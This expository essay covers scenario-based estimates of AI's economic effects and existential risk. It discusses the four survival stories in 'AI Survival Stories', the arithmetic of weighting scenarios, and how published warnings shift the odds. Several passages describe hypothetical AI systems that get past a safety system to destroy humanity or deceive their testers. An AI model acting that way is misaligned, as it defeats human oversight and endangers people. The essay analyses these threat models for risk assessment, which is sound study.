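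Economists have begun to report AI's effects scenario by scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, gives results for growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. The model takes a path of AI capability as an input and calculates the economic effects. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. A reader who thinks the extreme case improbable can still use the results for the other two, just as a reader of climate damage estimates can use those for the levels of warming they find plausible.

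In February 2026, the research firm Citrini published a scenario in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028, causing a panic in financial markets. Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* calls Citrini's piece a "scenario" in one sentence and "this forecast" in the next. But the article sensibly recommends mapping out the possible scenarios and preparing for them, instead of assuming mass unemployment.

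### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne split the estimate differently. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways this could happen.

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
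- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They find a problem with each scenario. A technical plateau may not help, because millions of AI systems at roughly human level could be dangerous without being superintelligent. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but every country would gain by continuing. Alignment is difficult because AI systems and people may compete for resources and people will try to control the systems. Oversight has to be almost perfect, since small risks add up over time. AI could help people make other AI safer, but new abilities would still sometimes develop faster than the safeguards.

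Like the blogger who reached 2.6%, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the conditional probabilities of failure. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The risk is about 66% if each has a 10% chance and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They also give a range for a pessimist who puts each chance between 5% and 25%. Their lower limit for the risk, 24%, looks like a mistake, because 0.75⁴ is about 32%.

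"AI Survival Stories" concludes that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in the survival stories. That depends on what counts as significant. An optimist could bring the risk down to about 1% by giving each of the four stories a 68% chance, which is confident but not obviously absurd. The multiple stage fallacy is also a danger, because the estimate depends on how many stories are counted. At 50% each, three stories would give a risk of 12.5% and five would give about 3%.

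Two of the examples are more informative when rearranged as a sum of the risk in each scenario, weighted by that scenario's probability. The "alignment fan" puts most hope in alignment, and the "cultural plateau fan" puts most hope in a ban. Both examples set the risk at zero if there is a technical plateau or a ban.

| | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a technical plateau | 10% | 5% |
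| Chance of a ban | 18% | 28.5% |
| Chance that extremely powerful AI exists | 72% | 66.5% |
| Conditional risk if it does | 30% | 72% |
| Overall risk | 21.6% | 47.9% |

The person who has more faith in a ban gives an overall risk more than twice the other's. Readers can't tell from the overall figures that the two nearly agree about whether anyone will build extremely powerful AI, and that almost all of the difference comes from what they expect to happen afterwards.

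These estimates are not directly comparable with most earlier ones. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, so a ban that lasted a century and then collapsed would not be enough. They count extinction, near-extinction and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI merely holds political power.

One survival story can also make another less likely. In an imagined case from the paper, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster to prompt a ban, AI development continues, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. The paper therefore suggests that safety advocates also work on making it more likely that an accident or near miss leads to a ban, which it calls "accident leveraging".

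How much this matters depends on the size of each effect. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a ban, and the risk is 40% without a ban and zero with one, so the overall risk is 28%. Better safety technology then reduces the chance of a ban to 20%. If it also cuts the risk without a ban to 30%, the overall risk falls to 24% and the technology was worthwhile. If it cuts that risk only to 36%, the overall risk rises slightly, to 28.8%.

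Cappelen and colleagues accept that the argument doesn't show that people should let any particular accident happen. Preventing an accident avoids harm that is certain, and may barely affect the chance of a ban. The hacking incidents of 2026 led to short pauses, lawsuits and proposed laws, but no ban, which suggests that an accident would have to be much worse to produce one.

### Deciding when the weights are guesses

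Nobody knows the weights in the weighted sum, and a precise answer such as 27.5% can make them look better founded than they are. Smith and Stern (2011) argue that in the climate case, missing probabilities rule out the standard method of comparing policies by their average outcome, but do not prevent rational action.

Lempert and colleagues propose starting from the policy instead of the forecast. An analyst runs thousands of possible futures through a model, as in the social cost calculation. Instead of averaging them, the analyst separates the futures where a policy works well from those where it works badly, then looks for what the bad ones have in common. Decision-makers consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the bad cases would have to be before they should choose a different policy.

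Suppose a safety measure would halve the conditional risk in the "almost no effort" scenario, from 60% to 30%, and make no difference in the other scenarios. A government thinks the measure is worth its cost if it lowers the overall risk by at least one percentage point. The government should then adopt the measure if the scenario has more than about a 3% chance. The scenario has a 5% chance under the hopeful weights and 40% under the gloomy ones, so people with either view could support adopting the measure.

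Some conclusions don't depend on the weights given to the scenarios. With the conditional risks in the example, the overall risk must be between 5% and 60%. Anyone who accepts those four numbers and considers a 5% risk intolerable can conclude that the overall risk is intolerable without predicting what governments will do.

This method still relies on subjective judgment, as Lempert and colleagues concede. Analysts choose the models, the range of futures and the policies to compare, and they can't find a policy's weaknesses in a future they never considered. For AI, the conditional risks are also guesses. Analysts can use the method to show that a disagreement over the weights doesn't matter for a particular decision, but not to establish that the 5% or the 60% is right.

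### Warnings that change the odds

Another problem with weighting the scenarios is that publishing an estimate can change the weights, because a government may act differently after it reads a forecast. The IPCC notes that uncertainty about the climate comes partly from human choices, not only from missing information.

Suppose experts publish the 27.5% estimate, and the alarm it causes shifts the probabilities from the original weights to the hopeful ones. The overall risk falls to 18%, so the published total is now too high, although all four conditional risks are as accurate as before. If governments then adopt strict rules and no catastrophe follows, critics will say the experts warned of disaster and were wrong.

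A forecaster who could predict how governments would react to a forecast could allow for that reaction. Suppose the risk would be 30% if nobody published anything, and each percentage point in the published figure prompts enough action to lower the risk by half a point. A published forecast of 30% would then be wrong, because the risk would fall to 15%, but a forecast of 20% would be right, because the risk would fall to 20%. In practice, few people can predict so precisely how governments will react to a report.

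Warnings can also increase the risk. A government that hears AI could become powerful enough to take over the world may decide to build it before a rival does. Scenarios with less safety effort would then become more likely, and the published estimate of total risk would be too low.

An expert who knows that a frightening number prompts action has a reason to exaggerate the risk, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to understate it. The IPCC calls a related problem "strategic uncertainty", in which people with better information can use it to their own advantage. Publishing the scenario weights separately from the risk under each scenario makes such distortions harder to hide, because experts in politics can challenge the weights and experts in AI can challenge the risk estimates.

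Separate numbers also make the forecast easier to judge later. If governments adopt strict national rules, the 15% for that scenario can be compared with what happens, while the 60% for "almost no effort" remains untested. Even the 15% is hard to test with one outcome. Suppose one expert had put the risk under strict rules at 5% and another at 30%, and an observer initially thought each equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happened, the observer's confidence in the first expert should rise only from 50% to about 58%.

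Better evidence would have to come from the steps leading up to the catastrophe. If the experts had predicted that AI systems would start deceiving their testers, and testers found this before the new rules came in, the warning would look well founded even though the catastrophe never came. If testers looked carefully and found no such deception, the warning would look more like a false alarm. Forecasters can make this check possible by writing down in advance which signs they expect in each scenario.
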